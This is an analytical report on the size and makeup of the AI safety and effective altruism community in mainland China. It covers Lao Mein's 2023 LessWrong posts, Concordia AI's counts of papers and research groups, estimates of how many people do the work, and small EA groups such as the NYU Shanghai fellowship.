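# The AI safety and effective altruism community in mainland China: its size, its organisations, and the part played by expatriates and Chinese people abroad

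## Who is meant, and where the dispute about the community began

A small number of people and organisations in mainland China work on the risks of advanced AI or take part in effective altruism, a movement with long ties to that work in Britain and the United States. The organisations include university research groups and a few independent bodies such as Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that Brian Tse founded. They also include the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that has represented China among other countries' AI safety institutes since February 2025. The people involved include some who grew up in China, foreigners who live there, and Chinese people who live abroad. Since at least 2023, observers have disagreed about how many people are involved and whether they amount to a field that could keep going without people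 and ideas from outside.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Many think reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is one of those ways. The rationalist community is distinct from EA, but the two overlap. It centres on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI risk, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone.

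AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Technical alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People can do alignment research without having heard of EA, and many people in EA work on malaria or farm animals instead. Field-building means recruiting, teaching, convening and funding people so that a subject becomes a line of work. It produces reading groups, courses and conferences, and can go on for years before it leads to a research paper.

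### One Chinese word for safety and security

In English, "safety" means preventing harm in general, as in aviation or engineering, while "security" usually implies an attacker. The Center for AI Policy pointed out in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that few languages make this distinction. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

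Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) shows how the meaning of *anquan* depends on context. Senior Communist Party leaders had for years spoken of keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control of the technology. China's first regulations aimed at AI required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms, mainly out of concern about content, including politically sensitive content. Then in July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan concluded that this meant protection against large-scale threats to public safety, because the document lists the item after food and drug safety and biosafety, and covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Only this last use comes close to what a LessWrong reader would call AI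 safety, and even there he could not tell exactly which risks the leadership had in mind.

Analysts often write "safety/security" where the Chinese is unclear. Sheehan does, and the newsletter ChinAI still did in 2026, in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, when describing a state research academy's tests. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) also uses the combined term, but separates the two meanings for the purpose of counting. It defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences such as accidents and misuse, and security as preventing attacks on the AI systems themselves. It excludes autonomous weapons and the security of model weights, data and buildings, but includes the robustness of models against adversarial attack, which many people would class as security. The remaining category is frontier AI safety, which covers work on the most capable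 general-purpose models, some narrow systems in dangerous domains such as bioengineering, and the severe risks of both.

Without such a line, a count of "AI safety in China" can come out at almost any size. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that several members of CnAISDA test AI models for problems ranging from outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Both kinds of testing can be called *anquan*, and a count of every job with that word in its title would include censors and network engineers. There is also disagreement about what counts as safe, which translation cannot settle. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies,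 and cites standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025.

### Residents, expatriates, returnees and the diaspora

In this report, mainland China excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. A mainland resident is anyone who lives on the mainland, whatever their passport. An expatriate is a mainland resident from elsewhere, and a returnee is a person from the mainland who studied or worked abroad and went back. A diaspora member is a person of Chinese origin who lives outside the mainland. None of these labels indicates what a person works on or whether they have any connection to EA.

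Someone who grew up in Hong Kong and works for a safety organisation in Beijing belongs to the mainland community by residence but is an expatriate by origin. "Expatriate" is an odd word for a Chinese citizen who may have read Chinese since childhood, so the complaint that a group consists mostly of expatriates means little until one knows which expatriates it includes. Concordia AI's survey of research covers Hong Kong as well as the mainland, and includes work under a University of Hong Kong professor alongside papers from Beijing and Shanghai.

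A mainland student who does safety research in California is also hard to classify, because the student is part of the diaspora while there but may be a returnee a few years later. Concordia AI had a similar problem with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It put ByteDance's Responsible AI team on its list of 11 key Chinese research groups, but left ByteDance off its chart of the groups' locations because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. Location probably matters more than employer for whether a field can sustain itself inside China, since a researcher in California does little to train students in Beijing. But students abroad are also an obvious source of future staff, and a count that leaves them out altogether misses that.

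Another case is the Beijing professor who studies alignment and has no tie to EA. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast account of a two-week visit that July, gives an example, though the host names none of the people he met. He asked a professor with many publications on AI safety whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)", meaning their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, over lunch, and whether they had read *AI 2027*, an American scenario of runaway AI. The professor said no to both, said *AI 2027* was "too political", and asked whether Americans really did trade such numbers. This is only one conversation, but it fits the impression given by *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the statements of senior Chinese figures. The essay describes their views as broadly reasonable and sometimes fuzzy, as if they had never been through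 an argument on LessWrong.

Defining the community by affiliation would exclude this professor, whose research is as much a part of AI safety in China as anyone's. This case matters more than the other two because The Cognitive Revolution's host also reported that China lacks a sector of safety nonprofits like America's and that universities do the equivalent work. If that is right, a person who looks for the Chinese community in EA and rationalist forums will miss most of the people who do the research.

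### Lao Mein's two posts

A Chinese LessWrong user with the pseudonym Lao Mein looked in the forums and, on 25 April 2023, posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023). Most later argument about the community addresses one or another of its claims.

Lao Mein was responding to Western readers who hoped a new Chinese guideline on AI meant that Beijing might join a treaty to restrain AI development. He thought they were fooling themselves. He considered the guideline public relations, or at most domestic regulation of data and training, and said people in China were busy talking about how poorly Baidu's language model compared with ChatGPT. He also described the people who were supposed to be spreading the Western message in China, as further evidence that nobody there was ready to do so.

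He wrote that he had looked through the Chinese EA, rationalist and AI safety forums and found them "mostly populated by expats or people physically outside of China." Most posts were in English, and they repeated or translated Western ideas. He knew of one significant organisation, Anyuan (安远, the Chinese name of Concordia AI), which did only field-building, and one group doing technical alignment, whose founder was paying for everything himself. Chinese members of EA had been building the field "for the past 5+ years, and I see no field." He expected the same result after another five. As far as he could tell, the main cause was a lack of "interfaces", meaning people who could work with both Western EA circles and Chinese technical ones. He added that the idea of EA itself was foreign to Chinese attitudes.

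Four weeks later, on 22 May, he organised his views in *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), which is harsher in tone. He wrote that AI safety was "almost nonexistent in China" outside the expatriate EA community. He guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in the field, called EA a "toxic brand", and proposed paying Chinese researchers well to do technical work in place of more field-building.

Lao Mein wrote as an insider to China who had not yet entered the field. He says "we" of the Chinese throughout, and reports that the coworkers he talked to about AI risk found it interesting and would have considered changing jobs if the pay were good. By his own account, he had worked only in smaller companies, had one semester of graduate study, and had just failed to get onto a degree programme. He wanted to enter AI safety at once and expected to ask for funding when he felt ready. He was therefore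 recommending that someone fund Chinese alignment research while hoping for a paid job in it himself. He was quite open about this interest, and it does not make his recommendation wrong.

### What he had to go on

He based his claims about the forums on his own reading of them, and gave no links, no count of members or posts, and no sample. When a commenter asked for the addresses, he answered that the forums of a group called Tian-xia were invite-only and mostly expatriate, and that he should probably dig deeper to find native Chinese discussions. This undermines his claims, because reading mostly expatriate forums would not have shown him any discussions that Chinese people were having elsewhere in Chinese.

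Several readers objected at the time. One complained that the post contained "~0 evidence" and very little argument, and that such empirical claims needed sources. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, thought it unfair to tell Chinese EA members that they were merely hoping a field would appear, since five years earlier EA had been far less mainstream even in the United States. This commenter had recently given an interview on AI safety to a Chinese magazine. It drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat, and a few readers got in touch to express interest. A newly registered user did not dispute that the results were thin, but said this was because about ten people had worked on field-building for a few years with too little money and too few skilled colleagues. If so, "5+ years" of field-building is a much weaker test than it sounds. Under the second post, one reader blamed the language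 barrier for nearly all of the inactivity.

Other comments support his case. A former master's student in data science at Tsinghua University in Beijing recalled no mention of AI safety there in 2020. Another commenter had co-written an article on existential risk for a Chinese academic newspaper and offered it as a hopeful sign. But he was not Chinese himself, and the newspaper had approached him after he published in *Time*, so the article brought Western ideas into Chinese-language discussion. The thread also shows how little people in this small community knew about one another. One commenter asked Lao Mein whether he knew of Concordia AI in Beijing, and another had heard of Concordia but not of Anyuan, which is another name for the same organisation.

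Lao Mein's statement that there was no field does not follow from what he saw in the forums, even if he described them accurately. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and in 2021 Wen Gao, the head of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on how an artificial general intelligence could escape human control. Concordia AI later counted an average of six frontier safety papers a month with substantial Chinese authorship over seven months of 2023, from about the time of the posts into the autumn. The papers don't show that there were jobs in AI safety, and the researchers may have spent most of their time on other work, but they do show that some research was being done. In Lao Mein's defence, he had no better survey of the field to consult. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which announced Concordia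 AI's first survey in October 2023, describes that survey as the first comprehensive one its authors knew of.

He was also unlucky in his timing. Sheehan says concern about extreme risks was marginal in Chinese debate until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier safety took off in 2023. That June, weeks after the second post, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on the subject with prominent Chinese and Western scientists.

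### Dates

- About 2018: Chinese EA members begin field-building, counting back from Lao Mein's "5+ years".
- 25 April and 22 May 2023: Lao Mein's two posts on LessWrong.
- October 2023: Concordia AI's first report on the state of AI safety in China.
- February 2025: launch of CnAISDA, on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit.
- July 2026: the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report, and the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University.
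- 23 September 2026: Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covers version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

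## How many people work on AI safety in mainland China

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety in mainland China can range from about a dozen to a few thousand, mostly because the estimators count different things. In May 2023, Lao Mein guessed at the number of jobs. Concordia AI counts research papers and the groups that write them, and its July 2026 edition lists 57 papers in a single month and 28 groups. A professor with an ordinary computer science job who supervises a few safety papers a year may lead one of those groups, but Lao Mein would probably not have counted that professor. Concordia AI's count leaves out people who work on AI safety full time but publish no technical papers.

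### Jobs and staff

In his second post, *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein guessed that there were 10 to 20 AI safety jobs, most of them held by expatriates and most by people in EA. He thought fewer than 10 people worked on technical alignment. He didn't list employers or positions. Nobody in the comments proposed another number, but the commenters may have known no more than he did. Because of the forums he read, he was more likely to hear about jobs held by expatriates in EA than about any others. His guess is probably best read as a rough figure for the jobs in the circles he knew that existed because somebody was worried about advanced AI.

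More than three years later, such jobs still seem scarce. Nick Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, wrote in ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) that he had met plenty of capable people there who wanted to work on AI safety full time. Apart from poorly funded PhD places, he wrote, they could aim for only "a handful of positions in a country of 1.4 billion people", so for most of them the subject was more of a hobby.

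Corvino does not say how many he means by a handful. He can't be counting everyone who is paid for safety work, because he also describes a whole programme on safe and trustworthy AI at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. He seems to mean jobs that a graduate could plan a career around, as people do in London or San Francisco. If so, he and Lao Mein are describing roughly the same thing and agree, but neither did a survey.

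Adding up the staff of organisations is also difficult. Corvino describes the independent organisations as mostly thinly staffed or financially opaque. The big institutions have plenty of staff, but none works mainly on safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a very large think tank under the industry ministry, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains models to be more capable. Even Shanghai AI Lab, which Corvino considers the closest to an exception, develops its own family of language models. Including these institutions in a headcount would require knowing what share of their staff work on safety.

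The total should exclude CnAISDA, because adding its members to the staff of their home institutions would count the same people twice. According to ChinaTalk, CnAISDA began without a budget or staff of its own and brought together people who already had jobs at Tsinghua, the two academies and elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats its launch as important evidence about the Chinese debate on AI safety, which it may well be.

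New laboratories are also a poor guide to how many people work on AI safety. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's review of 2024 reported that the local governments of Shanghai and Beijing had set up AI safety and governance labs in July and September of that year. Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai lab's activities since. It had over 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations in its database, and found that at least three government-backed research institutions had published tests for frontier risks. These counts don't show how many people write the tests, because one researcher can write several and a team of twenty may work on a single one.

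The largest group of paid AI safety staff may be in companies. ZDNet Korea (2025) reports that 17 major firms, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 that included setting up dedicated safety teams. However, Chinese companies must also take their generative AI products through a filing and registration process that tests for content and discrimination, and an *anquan* team of fifty people could spend nearly all its time on that.

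### Which papers Concordia AI counts

Papers are much easier to count than jobs because they are public. For the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected preprints and published papers from April 2023 to May 2024. A paper needed a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and had to deal with frontier models, which in practice meant large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI acknowledged that this excluded many safety papers on smaller models, but it wanted a clearly defined set that it could be confident about.

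The rule about model size affects some subjects more than others. Concordia AI found little Chinese work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It said this was partly because much of this research uses models too small to qualify.

The same rule can make the field appear to grow when nobody has joined it. Suppose a researcher spent years finding ways to fool small image classifiers, then started doing the same to chatbots that accept images. Only the later papers qualify, although the researcher does about as much safety work as before. Some of the growth in Concordia AI's figures probably comes from such switches, but it is hard to say how much.

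The count defines AI safety broadly. Besides alignment, it includes robustness against attack, tests for dangerous capabilities, and a category called systemic safety, which includes watermarks for AI-generated text and the detection of deepfakes. A paper on watermarking counts as much as one on how people could correct a model more capable than they are. Alignment was the most common subject in the 2024 edition, but it included improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Many LessWrong readers would regard that as ordinary product development. So Lao Mein probably had a much smaller field in mind than Concordia AI did when he guessed at the number of people in "technical alignment".

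Nor does a Chinese author have to live on the mainland, as the Hong Kong and ByteDance papers show.

### What makes a research group

Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper in its collection, whom it calls "anchor" authors. In this field, the senior people who guided the work are usually listed last. Concordia AI counted a group as key if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more of the papers. The spring 2024 edition listed 11 key groups.

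A group in this sense can be one productive professor and whoever is working with that professor at the time. For example, two centres at Tsinghua University appeared separately on the October 2023 list, but Concordia AI combined them in 2024 because Huang Minlie had led all the relevant work at both.

That merger reduced the number of groups by one. Concordia AI also raised its bar to the three papers just described, removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, and added four new ones. The total therefore fell from 13 to 11 between the first two editions, while the number of papers rose. Even so, Concordia AI said in the same edition that its data showed more Chinese research groups taking an interest in AI safety.

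Most of the people who lead these groups had made their names before frontier safety became a common subject in China. In 7 of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author appeared on an index, compiled by Stanford University researchers, of the most cited 2% of scientists in each field. The index's citation data stopped at the end of 2022, several months before the first paper in Concordia AI's collection, so these researchers must have earned their places with earlier work, much of it probably on other problems. Concordia AI took the honours as a sign that future safety research from these groups would be good, but admitted that such measures are incomplete and out of date. For a headcount, the honours matter because they suggest that many of the leaders were established computer scientists who had added safety to their existing work.

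Even so, the list counts against Lao Mein's estimate that "fewer than 10" people work in technical alignment. It implies that at least 11 senior researchers each guided three or more frontier safety papers in a period of about 13 months that began just before his posts. Without the ByteDance team there are still 10, and all of them had co-authors. His estimate can be right only on a strict definition of alignment. His figure for jobs is more plausible, since few of these researchers would have had a job in AI safety in the sense he meant.

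### Whether the yearly figures fit together

Concordia AI has published four editions of its report, the latest on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The figures below for the 2025 edition come from ZDNet Korea, and those for the 2026 edition come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Edition | Frontier safety papers a month | Key groups |
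|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | no comparable figure | 13, with a lower bar |
| May 2024 | average of 6 over seven months, then nearly 15 over the next six | 11 |
| 2025 | average up from 11 to 26 in a year | no figure reported |
| July 2026 | about 36 in June 2025, 57 in April 2026 | 28, of which 20 at universities |

Two things in the table look wrong. The 2024 edition ends at nearly 15 papers a month, but the 2025 edition starts from 11. The 2025 edition also gives 26 papers a month for a period that ended in June 2025, while the 2026 edition gives about 36 for that month.

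Changed criteria could explain both, but so could averaging slow and fast months together. Suppose the 2025 edition took the twelve months up to May 2024 as its starting point. Five of those months fall in the slow period, with about 6 papers each. The other seven had about 15 each, if May 2024 was like the months just before it. That makes about 135 papers in the year, or slightly over 11 a month.

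The figures of 26 and 36 papers a month are also consistent, because 26 is an average over roughly a year and 36 is the count for one month at the end of it. If output had risen steadily from 15 papers a month in spring 2024 to 36 in June 2025, the average over that period would have been 25.5.

So the paper counts are about what one would expect if Concordia AI had used the same criteria throughout, but they are too rough to rule out a modest change. Neither ZDNet Korea nor EconoTimes describes the criteria for the later editions.

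The group counts are harder to compare. If the threshold for counting a group stayed at three papers, some of the rise from 11 to 28 would have come from existing researchers publishing more, such as a professor who wrote two safety papers in 2023 and four in 2025. If Concordia AI raised the threshold again, as it did in 2024, the rise understates the growth. The threshold has less effect on the share of groups at universities, which was 20 of 28, or a little over 70%. In the 2024 edition, most groups were also at universities.

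The field's current growth rate is also uncertain. The increase from 36 papers to 57 is 58% in ten months, equivalent to about 74% a year. The average had more than doubled in the year before, so growth may have slowed. But the first figure compares two single months, while the second compares two yearly averages, and monthly output varies because researchers tend to post papers near conference deadlines.

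All of these numbers come from Concordia AI. ChinaTalk and EconoTimes repeat its figure that Shanghai AI Lab had a part in roughly one in ten papers, but they do not independently confirm it. Concordia AI also works to build the field it measures, so it has an interest in showing growth. However, it documented its method and its list of papers in a database. In 2024 it also tightened its rule for counting groups and published a lower count than the year before, although the looser rule would have shown a rise. Its counts are probably honest, but their main weakness here is that they measure the number of papers rather than the number of people.

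### From papers to people

A rough number of people can be worked out from the papers:

people = papers a year × authors per paper ÷ papers per author a year

Multiplying the number of papers by the average number of authors per paper gives the total number of names on the papers. Dividing by the average number of papers per author corrects for names that appear more than once. The formula is exact if both averages are true for the same set of papers. Here, only the number of papers is based on Concordia AI's counts, and both averages are assumptions.

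If the number of papers rose steadily from 36 a month in June 2025 to 57 a month in April 2026, the average was 46.5 a month, or about 560 a year.

For authors per paper, 7 is a reasonable middle value for work from large laboratories, and anything from 5 to 10 would be believable.

The average number of papers per author cannot be less than 1, since everyone in the set has written at least one. It is unlikely to be much higher, even though some professors put their names on a great many papers. If a laboratory publishes six papers with six authors each, and the same professor is an author on all six, 30 author places are left for other people. If 30 different students fill them, 31 people share 36 places, an average of about 1.2 papers each. If only 20 students fill them, because some worked on two papers, the average is about 1.7. A middle value of 1.5 and a range from 1.2 to 2 seem fair.

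| Case | Authors per paper | Papers per author | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Middle | 7 | 1.5 | about 2,600 |
| High | 10 | 1.2 | about 4,700 |

With the same middle values, the mid-2023 rate of 6 papers a month implies about 340 authors. Lao Mein guessed at the time that 10 to 20 people had jobs in the field. The two figures are compatible because the 340 can include people who helped with one paper for a few months.

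For the same reason, the 2,600 is not a count of AI safety researchers in mainland China. It includes a master's student who ran the experiments for one paper on jailbreaks and then took a job improving a shopping app, a professor with three safety papers and twenty on other subjects, and co-authors in California or Hong Kong. At the middle values, Shanghai AI Lab's one paper in ten would account for about 260 authors, but the lab co-wrote those papers with others, and many of the 260 presumably work elsewhere.

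Converting this to full-time work requires an assumption about how much of the year an average author spends on safety. If it is a fifth, 2,600 authors do the work of 520 full-time people. A tenth gives 260, and a half gives 1,300. No survey supports any of these shares. A fifth seems plausible for a group made up largely of students with one paper and professors with many other duties, but the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. It also measures the amount of work, not the number of jobs, so China could have 500 full-time equivalents even if almost nobody there had "AI safety" in their job title.

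The estimate also leaves out researchers who study only small models and people who write about policy, draft technical standards, run courses or organise conferences. It omits most staff at field-building organisations, as well as company engineers who test models but never publish. Many of the people Lao Mein and Corvino had in mind belong to these groups. In principle, there could have been almost no overlap between the 10 to 20 people of 2023 and the hundreds of paper authors from the same year.

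### Comparison with the rest of the world

Any estimate of China's share of the worldwide AI safety workforce depends almost entirely on which Chinese figure one picks. If the worldwide estimate counts full-time staff at organisations devoted to AI safety, the matching Chinese figure is the small number of posts that Lao Mein and Corvino describe, and China's share will look tiny. Dividing the 2,600 authors by the same worldwide estimate would make China's share look very large, but only because the Chinese figure would include every student with a single paper while the worldwide one left such students out.

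A worldwide estimate would be more comparable with the range of 260 to 1,300 if it counted full-time equivalents and included university researchers, but the two would also have to define safety the same way. Concordia AI's definition includes watermarking, deepfake detection and ordinary improvements to chatbot training. A count that began from the organisations known to EA and LessWrong would probably leave out most of that work, wherever it was done.

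The fairest comparison would apply Concordia AI's rules, including its tests for subject, model size and anchor authors, to papers from other countries. That would show China's share of published frontier safety research. To learn how many people in China work mainly on AI safety, someone would have to ask the 28 groups.

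## Effective altruism groups, and whether the idea suits China

A handful of EA groups and projects have operated in mainland China since 2022. They are harder to count than people who write safety papers, because they publish little and several of their organisers prefer not to be found. The groups and projects with a public record all look small, and some may have more members outside the mainland than in it.

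### Groups that were hard to find

Newcomers who looked for contacts in China often found none. In November 2021 *How to improve China Western coordination on EA issues*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked whether anyone was already using expertise on China to work on climate or AI. The person who posted it had spent six years at start-ups with operations in the United States and China. In February 2023 *Question about contacting EAs in China* described a search of a directory of Asian groups that had found none in China. One reply recommended going through personal connections and named the best person to ask, but the name has since been removed for privacy.

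That July, a student living in Shanghai wrote on the Forum that China had no EA groups and offered to start a national one. The student spoke both languages and had followed EA for two years, but had only one or two EA contacts in China, who did not seem very available. Another student had been running an EA course at a university in the same city, probably until a few weeks earlier. If someone that well placed could miss the course, a researcher counting groups from abroad could easily miss others. The EA Forum's index of posts about China lists no later announcement of a national group.

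In August 2022 an anonymous poster, gpcn, wrote in *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* that more people had begun to combine work on China with EA's priorities since 2018. Some of them planned further translations and outreach, and interested readers could contact them through a form. But gpcn still thought it wise to avoid "broad-based, low-fidelity outreach", meaning publicity to large audiences that would garble the ideas.

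This caution came from the movement's own advisers. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, warned in 2018 of the risks of trying to build a broad EA community in China, and its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued against hurried translation. The small number of visible groups is therefore partly what influential people in EA asked for. They may have known little about China themselves, since 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* says that few people in EA know much about the country.

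*State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau and colleagues, 2023) lists one group for China, the China Global Priorities Group. The group ran discussions, looked for gaps in talent and developed programmes for people working on China's role in the world's most pressing problems. It is listed as "Remote", so members could live outside China. The entry was still there in October 2026, but the group may have stopped meeting.

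The Tianxia Forum, the closed discussion site that Lao Mein had looked at, also mixed residents with outsiders. Applicants needed to have spent about 20 hours learning about global priorities research and existential risk. They also needed either moderately fluent Mandarin or a job in which they spent at least a fifth of their time on China. These rules could admit an American analyst of Chinese policy while excluding a Chinese computer scientist who had never read about these subjects. The application is a Google form, so anyone applying from the mainland had to get round the Chinese government's block on Google's services. These conditions largely explain why Lao Mein found mostly expatriates there.

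### A fellowship in Shanghai

The best-documented group is the Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university. A foreign student founded it in September 2022, after about a year and a half in EA, and ran it for two consecutive semesters. It was an eight-week course based on EA's usual introductory programme, with weekly readings and a discussion group. The student kept explicit EA terms out of the advertising and took advice on matters including the name, meeting places and emails.

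Twelve people took part in the final semester, and nine attended every meeting. About three went on to an EA conference, about three became vegetarian, and about four took a pledge or a trial pledge to give part of their income to charity. One was seriously considering a career in AI safety. Being vegetarian was hard because Shanghai restaurants often put small amounts of meat in dishes labelled vegetarian, and the vegan ones cost much more.

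These are good results for a small student course, but the organiser compiled them, and few people answered the exit survey because it went out after the school year had ended. NYU Shanghai also takes students from abroad, so the results do not show that the course appealed to twelve Chinese students. The fellowship was an ordinary size, as the median EA group worldwide that ran such a course in 2022 had 15.5 participants over the whole year.

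The NYU Shanghai group does not seem to have ended for lack of interest. It kept losing organisers because students can spend two semesters at other NYU campuses. The committee that approves student clubs was friendly, but worried about foreign influence because of the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The administration wanted the group to meet off campus, work with professors or merge with an existing club. The organiser thought that merging with, say, the philosophy or environmental club would compromise what was distinctive about EA.

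When the group's founder, who was from abroad, left, some fellows were willing to take over. The founder advised against it, partly for fear that others would misunderstand what they said about EA, in a country where people had to be careful even in academic settings. That may well have been prudent, since the successors would have borne the risk, but the group paused indefinitely.

### Later projects

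*Engaging international high school students in China into EA*, a student proposal published in July 2024, the same month as the organiser's retrospective, set out a plan to start clubs in schools that prepare Chinese teenagers for foreign universities. The students had decided against university clubs because the government watches those more closely. They expected few pupils to respond to the idea of changing career to work on a neglected problem, so they planned to attract them with leadership roles that would look good on a college application.

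Their estimate of the benefits was optimistic. They assumed that 100,000 students a year go abroad from international schools and that every student's parents would give ¥100 (about $14), or $1.4 million a year in total. The Shanghai organiser replied that the plan was particularly risky. According to the proposal, the idea had come from Charity Box, an EA organisation operating in China, which was willing to support it.

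A more ambitious project has an anonymous page on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. *EA Community Building Initiative in China* describes an organisation that publishes EA ideas in a form adapted to Chinese readers, then builds local groups from those readers. Its main aim is a community of effective donors. It had raised $3,934 of the $70,000 it wanted. The appeal is undated, but a donor's reference to one of Manifund's funding rounds suggests it is from 2024.

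The low total is weak evidence about demand in China, because the organisers appealed in English to people who mostly could not check their claims. When a commenter asked how they guarded against corruption, the organisers answered that they were quite open on their Chinese platforms but could not publish the details on Manifund without giving up their anonymity. They also wrote that most of their current funding came from wealthy individuals in China. If so, the project has more local backing than any other EA group known to have worked on the mainland.

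| Group or project | First known date | Latest sign of life |
|---|---|---|
| Arete Fellowship, NYU Shanghai | September 2022 | Paused indefinitely by July 2024 |
| Tianxia Forum | By April 2023 | Unknown |
| China Global Priorities Group | By 2023 | Entry still online in October 2026 |
| Charity Box | By July 2024 | Offered to support school clubs in July 2024 |
| Anonymous project on Manifund | Probably 2024 | Manifund marks the grant as active |

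The anonymous project and Charity Box seem the most likely to be still running, but there is no dated public evidence of either from 2026. The Forum's index shows no new mainland group after July 2024. Posts about farm animals in China continue, and one from April 2026 reports that a major Chinese meat supplier had adopted a cage-free policy. Some of the work that effective altruists care about is evidently continuing without a visible EA group behind it.

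### Hong Kong and Taiwan

Hong Kong's groups are much more visible. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, EA Hong Kong began in 2015 and by 2023 had five core organisers, two of them with grants to work part-time. Its introductory course had taken 107 people since 2020, its Slack channel had over 200 members, and its fortnightly socials drew between 8 and 20 people. A separate University of Hong Kong group formed in June 2023. A combined total for Hong Kong and the mainland would probably consist mostly of people in Hong Kong, and would hide the important difference that Hong Kong's organisers could register a company, recruit openly and publish their numbers.

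EA Hong Kong was still only looking into translating material into Chinese to reach more local people, so its size is weak evidence about what Chinese speakers in general think of EA. Taiwan is a better test. It had an active community with regular reading groups in 2017, which faded as leaders and other organisers left to study or work abroad. Much the same seems to have happened in Shanghai, though the group there also faced a suspicious committee. Indonesia's group in 2023 also depended on one overstretched expatriate who was likely to leave within a year. Small EA groups seem to be fragile across the region, so it would be a mistake to blame all of the mainland's difficulties on politics or culture.

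### What the membership figures leave out

In the *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% in the rest of Europe and 20% elsewhere. The last category covers mainland China along with Canada, Australia, India and many other countries. Even a fairly active Chinese community would barely show in the results. In the 2022 survey, which had 3,567 respondents, 20 people from China would have made up about 0.6%.

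The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, also held a census of them in December 2022. It received replies from 309 active groups in 56 countries, including 33 groups in Asia, and estimated that about 63 more had not replied. Its later breakdown by country included only countries with at least three groups in the census, so one or two mainland groups could have replied without appearing in it.

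In the census, the median group had 6 engaged members and the mean was 12. "Engaged" meant that a member had spent at least 100 hours on EA material and that this had some real consequence, such as a pledge or a choice of job. Five typical groups would then have between 30 and 60 engaged members in total. That is a guess at the size of the visible part of the mainland community, and it is on the high side if the groups share members or have many who live abroad.

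There is no good way to estimate the size of the hidden part of the community. Siddiqui and colleagues left out groups and people who did not want publicity. Somebody who took the Arete Fellowship may have learned a good deal about EA without joining anything with EA in its name, and might not think to answer a survey of the movement. The readers of the anonymous project's Chinese articles could outnumber the members of every group in the table, or be very few. The published figures support little beyond the claim that few mainland residents are visible in international EA.

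### The case that EA is a toxic brand

In *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein blamed the small numbers on "the idea of altruism itself" rather than on any single part of EA. His argument, pieced together from both posts and his replies to comments, is that Chinese people distrust anyone who professes altruism and regard volunteering and giving to charity as naive, so AI safety will do better in China if it cuts its ties to EA. He relied on his own experience in these two posts, but promised a later one with many citations.

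Other commenters gave reasons for the distrust. One wrote that most Chinese families remember being duped by people who claimed moral superiority and said they were working for the good of all. Another mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been EA's most famous donor. On this view, people don't object to the genuinely altruistic as long as they don't claim status or authority for it.

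China's best-known charity scandal fits this well. In 2011 a young woman called Guo Meimei showed off luxury cars and handbags on Weibo, a Chinese social network, under a verified job title that suggested a connection to the Red Cross. The Red Cross Society of China denied any link, but the public was furious, and its donations fell by more than half that year. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because an earthquake had raised donations in 2010.

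Donors' later behaviour fits the argument less well. After the 2013 earthquake in Sichuan, many gave to the One Foundation, a private charity set up by the actor Jet Li, instead of the Red Cross. They seem to have lost trust in one state-linked institution but still wanted to help. If that is typical, an EA group in China has to show that it is honest, which is what the commenter on Manifund was asking about. Secrecy protects organisers from political trouble, but it also makes them look more like the people Chinese donors have learned to avoid, because an anonymous group can hardly show in public that it is honest.

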